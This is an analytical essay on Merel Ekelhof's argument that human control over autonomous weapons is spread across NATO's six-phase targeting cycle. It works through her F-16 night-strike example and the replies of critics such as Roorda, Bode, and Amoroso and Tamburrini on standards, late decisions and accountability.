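# Merel Ekelhof's argument that human control over weapons is distributed across the military targeting cycle

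## Meaningful human control and the military targeting cycle

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions, such as the guns and missile batteries that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, have existed for decades. Newer sensors and software could allow such weapons to attack far less predictable targets. Since the early 2010s, governments, campaigners and lawyers have argued about how much control people must keep. Most agree that people must keep some, but they have not agreed on what that control consists of or when in an operation someone must exercise it.

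Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, joined this dispute in 2018 by arguing that many people already exercise control at many points in the process by which armed forces choose and attack targets. Her argument draws on two ideas that developed separately: the campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control" and the targeting cycle, the planning routine of NATO's military staffs.

States debate the issue under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon and whose members decide by consensus. They began meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and have met as the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017.

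### The demand for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, later wrote that the organisation had coined the full form, "meaningful human control over individual attacks" (Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*). Article 36 was responding to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the two statements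 and asked the government to explain what it meant by control.

Article 36 argued that setting the parameters of a weapon's mission is not enough for meaningful human control, because somebody always sets them and every weapon would pass the test. It asked that the operator, and others responsible for planning the attack, have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. It also asked that a human operator start the attack by a positive action, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

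On this view, human control must be exercised over each individual attack. One attack may cover several objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of target, context and effects. Article 36 did not ask for a human decision behind every shot. It acknowledged that ship-mounted anti-missile systems and "sensor-fuzed" munitions already fire automatically, and that the case for their lawful use depends on an operator who understands the sensor and limits where and for how long it operates. It criticized British doctrine for giving no guidance on how to set such limits.

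Three years later Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff worked the idea out for delegates to the CCW. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), began from two premises: that most people find a machine applying force with no human control unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control anything in a substantive sense. They then listed four elements of control:

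- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes spread these elements across layers of control before, during and after the use of force, so that design, training and courts all have a part. But they put the tactical level at the centre. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians, and Roff and Moyes read this as a duty that people must discharge for each attack. In their view, control must therefore exist at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgment, and orders from a commander at the operational or strategic level cannot substitute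 for it. They worried that autonomy would tempt armed forces to stretch the word "attack" to cover a whole campaign, leaving the commander who approves it with little idea of what the weapon will hit. They conceded that the law does not fix the limits of an attack in space or time, so their central unit, the individual attack, is rather loosely defined.

The American wording is slightly older than the British one. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave it as the rule in March 2026. A 2018 US government white paper explained that "appropriate" is "a flexible term"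 because no single level of judgment suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw that flexibility as a defect and criticised the department for leaving the old ambiguities in place. Britain has since adopted a similarly flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners credited it with recognising that a line exists but complained that it lacked detail.

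The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions", and counts a weapon as autonomous if it performs both without human intervention. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) noted that the US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words, and that most of the legal and ethical debate starts from this definition. People who share the definition still disagree about the remedy. The paper called the requirement of meaningful human control, as it then stood, "little more than an empty box". Part of the trouble is ambiguous wording. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so "meaningful human control" could refer to control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

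The approaches differ, but they all focus mostly on the weapon and its use. The ICRC's functions are those a weapon performs after activation. The American rule concerns how engineers build the weapon, although its mention of commanders could also cover judgment exercised earlier. Article 36 and Roff and Moyes consider more of the context, including the planners, but they still assess all of it by what people know and do at the time of the attack.

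### NATO's six phases

Military staffs use "targeting" to mean a process much longer than an attack. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes this process using NATO doctrine and Ekelhof's fieldwork. She attended targeting courses, wargames and exercises, and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, including weapons specialists and legal advisers. She used an earlier edition of the doctrine than the current *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021), which keeps the six phases she described but moves some of the work between them. The phases form a cycle, but in practice they overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones.

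Politicians act before the cycle begins. The North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member states, decides to intervene, sets the political aims and approves "target sets", broad categories such as air defences or military supplies. In **phase one**, the commander of the joint task force turns those aims into military objectives and issues guidance, including restrictions on harm to civilians. This phase produces a targeting annex to the operation plan, which also sets out who may approve which strikes. Ekelhof found that objectives can be vague, which causes difficulties in later phases. She quoted a warning from US Air Force doctrine that staffs caught up in daily business may slide into "blind target servicing".

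**Phase two**, target development, turns the broad categories into particular targets. Ekelhof divided it into five steps, which staffs cannot easily separate in practice.

1. *Analysis.* Specialists study the enemy's systems as wholes to find the points where an attack would serve the commander's objectives. This can take many months. An oil refinery, for instance, calls for someone who knows refineries, because a strike on the wrong part could start a great fire, endanger the people nearby and wreck the plant beyond repair.
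2. *Vetting.* Staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the target really performs the function they ascribe to it.
3. *Validation.* They ask whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force), and what would follow from leaving it alone.
4. *Nomination.* The air, land, maritime and special operations components put validated targets forward for approval.
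5. *Prioritisation.* A board of advisers and national representatives discusses the ranked targets, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.

Intelligence staff do much of this work, and Ekelhof estimates that they arguably do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting. NATO doctrine has changed since she wrote. NATO no longer uses the word "vetting", which it now regards as a national responsibility, and instead describes an intelligence-led "quality control" with much the same purpose. A Target Validation Board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then validates the targets. NATO also now ranks the targets later. Ekelhof gave the joint prioritised target list as the main product of phase two, but in the 2021 edition that phase ends with validated targets on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if special limits apply to them. Protected sites go on a no-strike list.

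In **phase three**, capabilities analysis, planners choose the means. They work out which weapons, how many of them, or which non-lethal measures would produce the desired effect, a process called weaponeering. This phase also includes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the unintended deaths, injuries and destruction that an attack may cause. NATO has no method of its own for this and uses the American one: certified analysts look at the target's location and its distance from civilian objects, then model how a different weapon or time of attack would change the result. The estimate informs but does not decide the legal test of proportionality, which is whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. NATO says the method should "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". Under the current edition, this phase produces a list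 of nominated targets and a draft of the prioritised list.

In **phase four** the commander gives final approval to the prioritised list, which then counts as a formal order to engage the targets on it, and assigns each target to a component of the force. The Council authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation, and the commander must refer a target to a higher authority if striking it would exceed the commander's share of that authorisation. Sensitive targets may go to NATO's supreme commander in Europe or to the Council itself. Each member state can also refuse to let its forces take part in a strike. The phase produces the approved list and a separate list for each component.

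**Phase five**, mission planning and execution, is the first in which weapons are released. The component's planners repeat the earlier steps in finer detail and issue orders, such as the air tasking order that assigns aircraft to missions. Ekelhof described execution as a sequence of six steps. Sensors or analysts *find* a possible target, and staff *fix* its identity and position. They then *track* it, which includes watching how civilians move around it. To *target* it, they match a weapon to it, check the restrictions and obtain final approval. The force then *engages* the target, and staff *assess* whether to strike again. NATO has since added "exploit" before "assess", for opportunities that a strike creates, and now presents the sequence as one of three that components may use. Even after approval, the people carrying out the attack have their own duty to cancel or suspend it if they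 learn that the target is not a military one or that civilian harm would be excessive.

Assessment is the sixth and last phase. Intelligence and operations staff report how far the attack produced the intended effects, whether it had unwanted ones, and whether to strike again or take the target off the list. NATO now expects the assessment to include a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Ekelhof added that the assessment should also help determine whether the attack was lawful, and that this is hard to establish from the air because collateral damage may be visible only on the ground. The findings go back to the commander and can change the objectives of the next cycle.

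### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much of this work comes before a strike depends on the time available. In *deliberate targeting*, staff plan attacks on known, validated targets. They either schedule an attack for a set time or keep it "on call" until the target appears in the expected way. *Dynamic targeting* deals with targets that came to light, or came within reach, too late for deliberate planning, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are already on a list but have not yet been acted on. Others are unexpected, and staff must still develop, validate and prioritise them, only much faster. The two methods can be combined, as when staff plan an on-call attack deliberately but the force executes it by the dynamic method, as it normally does.

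The proportion between them depends partly on preparation. Ekelhof reported that allies find it politically awkward to analyse the target systems of countries with which they are at peace. NATO could therefore enter a war with few prepared targets, run out of them within days or weeks, and from then on mostly react to events. Some fighting also falls outside the cycle, because NATO excludes close combat from its targeting procedures and does not let them limit the right of self-defence. Ekelhof left self-defence out of her analysis too, so it does not cover most of the automatic defensive weapons already in service.

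The word "select" in the ICRC's definition is ambiguous when applied to this cycle. An autonomous weapon selects in phase five, when its sensors match something to a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signal or heat signature. NATO's staffs select in phase two, sometimes months before, and a commander confirms the choice in phase four. Several people may have studied the target before launch if it is a fixed radar station, but they may have approved only the type of target and the area if the weapon is to search for any radar that fits the profile. The ambiguity leaves open at which of these points a human must be in control.

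## Ekelhof's argument that control is already distributed

Ekelhof argues that people already exercise control at all of these points, so a debate that focuses on only one misdescribes how armed forces work. She developed the argument as a doctoral researcher in law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, on a commission from the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs. She has also been UNIDIR's lead researcher on AI and autonomy. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported her later appointment as an exchange officer at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and described her as a certified NATO targeteer.

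Ekelhof first went through the targeting cycle phase by phase in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, published in summer 2018. That August she applied the same approach to a single air strike in *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, she concluded that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role and governing autonomous weapons. Her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (Ekelhof, 2019), followed that December.

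NATO warns that its targeting doctrine "requires judgment in application", and Ekelhof wanted to know how practitioners apply it. She consulted at least fifty of them, some in formal interviews and others informally. They came from several countries and commands, and included lawyers, weapons specialists, intelligence officers, planners, commanders and operators.

Few civilians who write about autonomous weapons have had Ekelhof's access, but that access also makes her work hard to check. She keeps most of her informants anonymous, and the Dutch defence ministry, which had helped to commission the research, cleared the information in the 2018 article for release. Most of her account of procedure matches the published doctrine, but her account of practice, including what happens in a cockpit, depends far more on what her informants told her.

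### A night strike through cloud

Her main example is an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound at night, under an overcast sky and in heavy rain. It carries JDAMs (Joint Direct Attack Munitions), which steer themselves to a set of coordinates by GPS. Planners chose the target in advance, so this is deliberate targeting, but the pilot still goes through the six execution steps, from find to assess. Ekelhof presents the example as a routine operation and does not tie it to an actual strike. She relied mostly on interviews for the aircrew's part because few authors have written about it.

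The pilot's knowledge of the target comes from the briefing. The pilot studies a target package that other people produced. It describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the exact point the bombs should hit, the recommended number and type of weapons, and the weather forecast. It also contains a collateral damage estimate, which is low as long as the force applies mitigating measures that planners have already set.

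To *find* the target, the pilot flies to the weapon's envelope, the area from which the bomb can reach it. The coordinates are already in the system, so Ekelhof regards this as more of a navigational task. *Fixing* a target normally means focusing sensors on it until the crew has positively identified it. In cloud and rain, the pilot typically won't confirm it by eye, and trusts the operational command's validation of the compound before take-off, the aircraft's systems and the bomb's guidance. The pilot has almost nothing to *track* because the compound doesn't move.

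Questions of law, policy, collateral damage and risk to friendly forces normally come up in the *target* step. In this mission, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already dealt with them at the operational level, and the pilot only loads the coordinates and the course, angle and velocity of impact. When the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, superiors often let the pilot strike without asking for approval in flight. This nominally gives the pilot more discretion, but no new information to base a decision on.

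To *engage*, the pilot waits until the aircraft is inside the envelope and a computer suggests the best moment, then presses the release switch, which aircrews call "pickling". The bomb follows satellite signals to the coordinates, so the pilot does not have to aim by eye or hold a laser on the compound. Ekelhof thinks it unrealistic to assume that the pilot sees the target or its surroundings at any stage. Poor visibility also limits the last step, *assess*. The pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit, so others must gather more information to establish the damage.

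The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law in any of these steps. The pilot still has a legal duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but on a night like this could hardly discover a reason to do so without someone else's help.

### The argument in four steps

Ekelhof does not number her premises, but the argument runs as follows.

1. The debate takes it for granted that the operators of today's weapons exercise meaningful control. States and campaigners speak of *maintaining* human control, and some of them look to current operations to learn what the phrase should mean.
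2. In routine missions the operator often does little that fits the usual descriptions of such control. The F-16 pilot releases a bomb on a computer's cue, over a place the pilot cannot see, relying on checks that other people made.
3. Many people make the critical decisions, at many junctures, and often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. They formulate objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate collateral damage, assess proportionality and decide on restrictions.
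4. The question should therefore be how the military organisation can, or cannot, ensure meaningful control over critical targeting decisions. Asking whether the operator has it over the weapon may be the wrong question.

Her second premise leaves open whether the pilot exercises meaningful control. She writes that one could argue that pickling is not an informed and conscious decision, but also that it is, because the pilot anticipates what a particular weapon will do to a known target, provided the briefing contained enough information to ensure that the strike is lawful. If the second reading is right, the pilot does exercise meaningful control, but only because of what other people did beforehand, which would still support her third premise.

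Ekelhof proposes describing the human role as *distributed control*, meaning control "spread across a range of individuals (and sometimes technologies)" whose work falls in different phases of the targeting cycle. Using a weapon is only one part of that cycle. The definition covers where control lies but not how much of it there is, so a badly run targeting staff would also have distributed control. It also allows machines to hold part of the control, as in the F-16 example, where a computer times the release and the bomb steers itself.

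The definition goes with a broader idea of the "critical functions" that the ICRC ascribes to weapons. Ekelhof argued that staffs consider target selection in several phases, and that it need not be directly connected to a weapon. She compared debating only the use of weapons to doing a jigsaw puzzle while looking at one corner of it through a straw. She cited work by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on US drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan as evidence that the earlier phases affect who gets hurt. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. This is probably the best support for her third premise, because it concerns the results of real operations rather than doctrine about who is supposed to decide what.

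Ekelhof thinks meaningful human control could still serve as a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but only if those who apply it recognise that control is distributed. She also warns that a new regulation or political declaration based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. She does not explain how, but a rule written entirely around the operator might draw attention away from the duties that humanitarian law already places on those who plan an attack. States might also find that their own lawful missions fall short of the new standard and interpret it so loosely that it constrains nobody.

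Her first premise fits most of the UN debate better than it fits the work of those who developed the concept. Article 36 counted planners among those who need adequate information. The F-16 strike might well meet that requirement, since the planners knew a great deal and passed much of it on. Ekelhof's example does conflict with Roff and Moyes, who wanted the legal judgment made at the tactical level. The legal judgment about the compound was made at the operational level, before take-off, and the pilot made no further one.

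### How typical is the F-16 strike?

Almost every feature of the example reduces the pilot's role. The target is fixed, the weather hides it, the bomb guides itself and few civilians are at risk. If the target were a moving vehicle on a clear day and the bomb were laser-guided, the pilot would have to watch the target and keep the laser on it. If civilians were close by, the decision to strike might go back up the chain of command during the flight. Ekelhof calls the mission one of several possible examples, but she gives no figures for how often pilots fly missions like it.

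That does little to weaken her case against the first premise of the debate, that operators of manned weapons exercise meaningful control as a matter of course. One routine mission in which such control is doubtful is enough to call that premise into question. The third premise needs more evidence, because it generalises about how armed forces make decisions, and the conclusion depends on it.

Dynamic targeting is the obvious test of Ekelhof's argument, because no one can have spent months studying a target that appears an hour before the attack. In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) judged control at the planning stage largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting. They were answering the Dutch government's view that humans stay in control through a "wider loop" of decisions,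 but their objection also applies to Ekelhof's argument.

Ekelhof's partial reply is that dynamic targeting goes through much the same steps, and that objectives, law, rules of engagement and national restrictions set earlier apply to it equally. In her account, the pilot on a dynamic mission may know less than the one in the example. The briefing may consist of an area to patrol, with a few details passed on in flight, and the pilot may not know what type of target it is or why it matters. So dynamic missions can support her second premise even as they weaken the third. Control is still distributed, but the earlier decisions concern kinds of target and general limits, and a few people must judge the particular object quickly. She concedes that the pilot's role in ensuring legal compliance may be very different on such missions.

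Another difficulty is Ekelhof's claim that staffs choose targets before they think about weapons. She writes that there is "no consideration (yet)" of the appropriate means when the operational level develops and approves a target. But Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, a chapter in a NATO volume on autonomous systems, wrote that it is not uncommon for planners to pick targets to suit the weapons they have, because weapons are scarce. Ekelhof's own longer article also says that the prioritised list at the end of phase two includes a proposed means, lethal or non-lethal, for each target. Many people still make the decisions, but their early choices depend more on weapons than she suggests. This matters for autonomous weapons because a staff with a weapon that recognises only radars has a reason to look for radars.

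Ekelhof states several limits to her argument. She leaves out self-defence because forces acting in self-defence have less time to plan and fewer policy constraints. She says dynamic targeting raises distinct issues that she does not pursue in the article. Her examples of new technology are mostly American, and she omits Chinese and Russian developments because she lacked reliable sources. She describes NATO practice as "mostly Western", and her evidence cannot show whether other armed forces have boards, lawyers and collateral damage analysts who do comparable work.

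Even within NATO, the well-staffed process may not last beyond the start of a war, because forces can run out of prepared targets. According to Ekelhof, NATO members overestimated their targeting capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the beginning of the campaign against Islamic State. These campaigns were all against much weaker opponents. Her evidence is therefore strongest for planned strikes by a Western coalition with ample time to prepare. Such strikes would probably make up a smaller share of all strikes in a war against an equal.

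### Roorda, Umbrello and Verdiesen

Roorda had used NATO's targeting cycle to defend autonomous weapons three years before Ekelhof's articles, and thanked her for comments on the draft. He argued that humanitarian law requires attacks to have lawful effects, and that people can secure these by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon. The law does not, in his view, require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. Since people also set the goals and choose the targets, he concluded that "weapon systems are never truly autonomous", and that those who see humans dropping out of the loop define it very narrowly.

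So far Roorda and Ekelhof largely agree. But Roorda keeps one central decision, at the point after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a cruise missile that its operators can redirect in flight, that point comes when redirection is no longer feasible. For a platform programmed to search an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, perhaps long before the platform fires. Whoever takes this decision must be satisfied that the effects will be lawful, given the situation and how it may change, the way the weapon works, the quality of the intelligence and the applicable rules. If in doubt, that person can postpone the attack or restrict it, for instance by shrinking the area or shortening the time. Roorda noticed that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because they understand it less well.

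Ekelhof doubts that an ultimate decision of this sort describes military practice, and her F-16 example shows why. The point of no return comes when the pilot presses the switch, yet the pilot takes most of what Roorda asks for on trust. But Roorda can name a person who must be convinced before the attack goes ahead, and Ekelhof's description alone does not identify one. Roorda thought that meaningful human control added nothing to existing law and good procedure. Ekelhof is less reassured, keeping it as a possible threshold and warning that careless use of new technology in the targeting cycle could cause an unacceptable loss of control.

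The philosopher Steven Umbrello extends the argument to the people who build the weapons. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021), he objects, much as Ekelhof does, that the usual picture of a fully autonomous weapon ignores military planning. He then combines control through military planning and decision-making with control through design, where engineers should make sure that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that people can trace responsibility for what it does. Umbrello holds that "full" autonomy stops being a problem once both levels of control are in place. Ekelhof does not make that claim. She writes about the armed forces' own process, and although she expects new technology to shift some responsibility to developers, she does not work out what they would have to do.

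Ilse Verdiesen was more concerned with who supervises the process. Her doctoral thesis at Delft, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), arranges the means of control in a grid. Its three layers are the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern them, each considered before, during and after deployment. She filled in the grid for the Dutch armed forces, using Ekelhof's account of the six phases to describe control during deployment. After a mission, the Dutch government publishes an evaluation for parliament and sometimes orders a second review five years later. Schipper (2025), a student at Radboud University, observed that nobody had tested the framework in a military setting, and presented it to eleven people working in or with the Dutch military.

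Ekelhof argues that the targeting process is where people exercise control. Verdiesen accepts that, but points out that no independent institution monitors the process during an operation. She treats this as a gap in accountability that autonomous weapons would expose.

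## Whether distributed control is enough

Ekelhof shows where in the targeting cycle people make decisions, but she says much less about how good those decisions have to be. The most important critics on this question defend views of weapons, law or technology that conflict with hers, though they don't address her by name.

### Practice as a standard

Armed forces divide control among many people, but that does not mean they have enough of it. A large staff can still approve bad targets in a hurry. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, goes further and argues that practice has been lowering the standard. According to Bode, states' idea of adequate human control comes largely from how they have designed and used weapons since the 1960s. These practices have gradually produced a social norm, an unwritten understanding of what is appropriate, without anyone choosing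 it. Bode does not argue against Ekelhof, and cites Ekelhof only in footnotes, partly to support the point that targeting has many stages.

Bode's oldest case is air defence systems, which some 89 states operate. Designers automated them because people reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The operator became a supervisor who may have nothing useful to do for long periods, may not understand what the system is doing, and then has a few seconds to allow or stop an attack. Bode thinks these problems contributed to past failures, and cites three airliners shot down (in 1988, 2014 and 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

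Loitering munitions are the newer case. They circle over an area before diving onto a target, and at least 15 armed forces have them. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, so the exact target may be unknown at launch. Most manufacturers say that a person supervises or authorises the attack. In Bode's view, states have come to accept this weaker kind of control as sufficient.

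If Bode is right, describing current practice accurately could help to entrench it. But air defence is mostly self-defence, which Ekelhof leaves out, and loitering munitions are used in phase five. Neither case provides much evidence about the analysts, lawyers and boards in the earlier phases, and Ekelhof's argument depends on them.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz raises a more philosophical difficulty for distributed control, though she does not mention Ekelhof. She says that the operator of a weapon that relies on AI becomes "an interactive element within the artificial system", whereas most of the debate treats a weapon as a tool that its user directs. The operator sees what the interface shows, at a speed the machine sets, and tends to trust it. Schwarz holds that a moral agent must be able to *take* responsibility,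 which requires adequate knowledge and a decision that is really the agent's own. She argues that this becomes harder as decisions are distributed among interfaces and components.

Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, who releases a bomb on a computer's cue, fits this description fairly closely, but the analyst who has spent months studying a refinery does not. Much of Schwarz's evidence concerns people who must respond quickly to a computer's advice, and it is weaker for planners who have more time and can disagree with colleagues.

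The best reply to both critics is that Ekelhof does not offer practice as the standard, since she keeps meaningful human control as a possible threshold. She still needs a standard, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) supply one in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They say that human control has three jobs: to catch the weapon's errors before they harm civilians, to make sure that someone can be held criminally responsible, and to keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. One could ask whether a whole targeting staff does these jobs. Bode similarly recommends that states spell out what each person in the chain is there to achieve, from a system's design onwards, which is close to Ekelhof's approach with a standard added.

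### Early decisions and late ones

A harder objection is that decisions made early in the cycle cannot replace decisions made at the time of the attack. In a hypothetical variation on the compound strike, the force instead sends a weapon to search the surrounding area for two hours and attack anything that matches the profile of an enemy air-defence radar. Israel's Harpy NG, an existing weapon of this kind, can search for radars for up to nine hours.

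| Phase | F-16 against the compound | Weapon searching for radars |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets the aim and the limits on civilian harm. | The same. |
| 2. Target development | Staff study, check and validate this compound. | Staff validate a type of radar and an area. They do not know which object the weapon will find. |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners choose a bomb and estimate the harm around a known point. | Planners choose the weapon, profile, area and time limit. They must estimate the harm for every place where a radar might stand. |
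| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves this compound. | The commander approves a type of target, an area and a period. |
| 5. Execution | The pilot flies to the coordinates and releases the bomb. | The crew launches the weapon. Its sensors find and identify a signal, and it attacks. |
| 6. Assessment | Staff find out what happened to the compound. | Staff must first find out what the weapon hit. |

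People make decisions in all six phases of both operations, so counting those decisions would hardly distinguish the two. The difference is that someone approved the specific target in the F-16 case, but no one did here. If the enemy parks the radar beside a school ninety minutes into the search, no one will have considered whether to attack it there.

Article 36's August 2019 paper on target profiles distinguishes ordinary bombs and shells, where a person decides "where and when" force will fall, from sensor-driven weapons, where a person specifies a "what" and the time and place depend on what the sensors detect. This "what", the target profile, only approximates what the user intends. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes under more than 150 kilograms is meant for military vehicles, but a civilian lorry will also set it off. Article 36 therefore wants commanders to know what else fits a profile,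 to limit the area and duration of the search, and to make their legal judgment close enough to the attack that it is still relevant. It would prohibit profiles that change during use and suggests prohibiting any that represent people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also object to the Dutch "wider loop" for a reason besides its weakness in dynamic targeting. They argue that a state owes civilians care throughout an attack, and that if its control ends at the planning stage, it can no longer influence events to meet that duty. Their default rule is that a person must select each target, although a program may suggest candidates. States could agree on exceptions. For example, in a planned attack, where people have already chosen the target, the operator would only have to confirm that nothing had changed to make the attack unlawful. Early decisions can therefore reduce the late check in their scheme,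 but not remove it. They reject weapons that choose targets freely within a preset area and time, unless these limits are so narrow that the choice can still be traced to a person.

An earlier version of Britain's Brimstone missile had to find its own targets within an area that an operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. The case shows that a professional force wanted a human choice late in the targeting process. It also supports Ekelhof, because the restriction came from rules that people had written before any particular attack.

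Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, offers the most developed reply. His doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), examines how commanders can use existing targeting procedures to keep autonomous weapons within the law. It uses flowcharts to show when they may not use such a weapon and what extra precautions it requires. His earlier article, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which cites Ekelhof, breaks control down into connected parts. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on where it operates. Awareness and those limits make the result more predictable, and accountability depends on the other parts. In the radar example, planners who learn that the profile also matches civilian radars could, before launch, move the search away from the airport, shorten it to twenty minutes or choose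 a different weapon.

Control also does not have to be exercised at the moment of attack. Nobody steers an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, and the legal judgment about Ekelhof's compound was made before take-off. Even the ICRC, in a 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, asked only that legal assessments be "reasonably proximate in time" to the attack and that planning assumptions stay valid until then. An assessment of a compound may well still hold a day later because the compound does not move, but an assessment of a mobile radar can be out of date within minutes. Early decisions can therefore replace late ones only for as long as the facts behind them hold. The two-hour search might meet that condition on the open sea, far from civilian shipping, but it almost certainly would not near a town unless someone was watching and could call off the attack.

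Ekelhof's argument will not satisfy people who think that human dignity requires a person to decide on each killing, because no amount of planning provides that decision. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, notes that some objections to autonomous weapons, such as the fear that they make war politically easier, may justify requiring a minimum of human involvement for its own sake, apart from control. The demand for a human decision on each killing seems to be an objection of the same kind.

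### Who answers for a bad strike

Suppose the weapon destroys a weather radar at a civilian airport. Everyone involved has an excuse. The intelligence officer thought the profile was accurate, the planner's map did not show the radar, the commander trusted them both, and the crew launched as ordered.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call this an accountability gap. A war crime requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon would do may have had neither. Manufacturers, programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say they played only a limited part. The philosopher Susanne Burri answers that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where it can reliably recognise lawful targets, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that commanders can always know which situation they are in. They cite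 a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. In a crowded and changing area, a commander may be unable to tell whether the situation is similar to the one the staff planned for.

Ekelhof concedes much of this. She wrote in 2018 that responsibility for critical decisions is "spread across the entire process", which allows for checks but also leaves room for mistakes. She described a chain of people and machines in which each decision limits the later ones. She warned that new technology could result in "a lack of accountability" if armed forces introduce it without considering its effects.

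Ekelhof's argument has some support in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks. The article places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a plural phrase that includes planners. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks in which that harm would be excessive. An intelligence officer's mistake does not excuse the planner from checking the map, or the commander from asking how old it is. In this respect, Ekelhof's account fits the law better than one that holds only the person at the trigger responsible.

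People can breach a duty without committing a crime. A military staff could fail to take feasible precautions through many small acts of carelessness, without anyone having the intent or knowledge that a conviction requires. The state would still be responsible for the breach, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation from a state does not replace the punishment of individuals, because the two serve different purposes. The same problem could arise after a strike by a manned aircraft, but autonomy makes it worse by adding people to the chain and making the result harder to foresee.

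People can still be held responsible when control is distributed, but someone has to assign that responsibility beforehand. For the radar search, that would mean naming who is responsible for the profile, the area and time limit, and the decision to launch. Ekelhof helps identify these people but does not say what each should be responsible for.

### Software in the earlier phases

The replies so far depend on people making sound decisions before launch. Ekelhof saw that software might change this. In 2018 she wrote that the tasks of software used in target development are "potentially even more critical" than those of autonomous weapons. Such software can affect which targets reach the approved list by determining what analysts see and how they understand it. She thought the debate should not exclude these systems just because they carry no weapon.

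Her main example was Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme to bring machine learning into military work. Its first task was to automate the analysis of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. One person would have needed 24 years to watch the footage drones recorded in 2008 alone, and a decade later analysts could still process only 10 to 15 percent of what came in. They spent about 80 percent of their time on routine work such as counting objects and typing data into spreadsheets. Maven's software was to identify and label relevant activity. Ekelhof asked what would follow from labels such as "combatant" or "hostile intent", and whether analysts would trust the software too much or too little. She expected demand for software that analyses whole target systems, and thought systems might one day propose specific targets.

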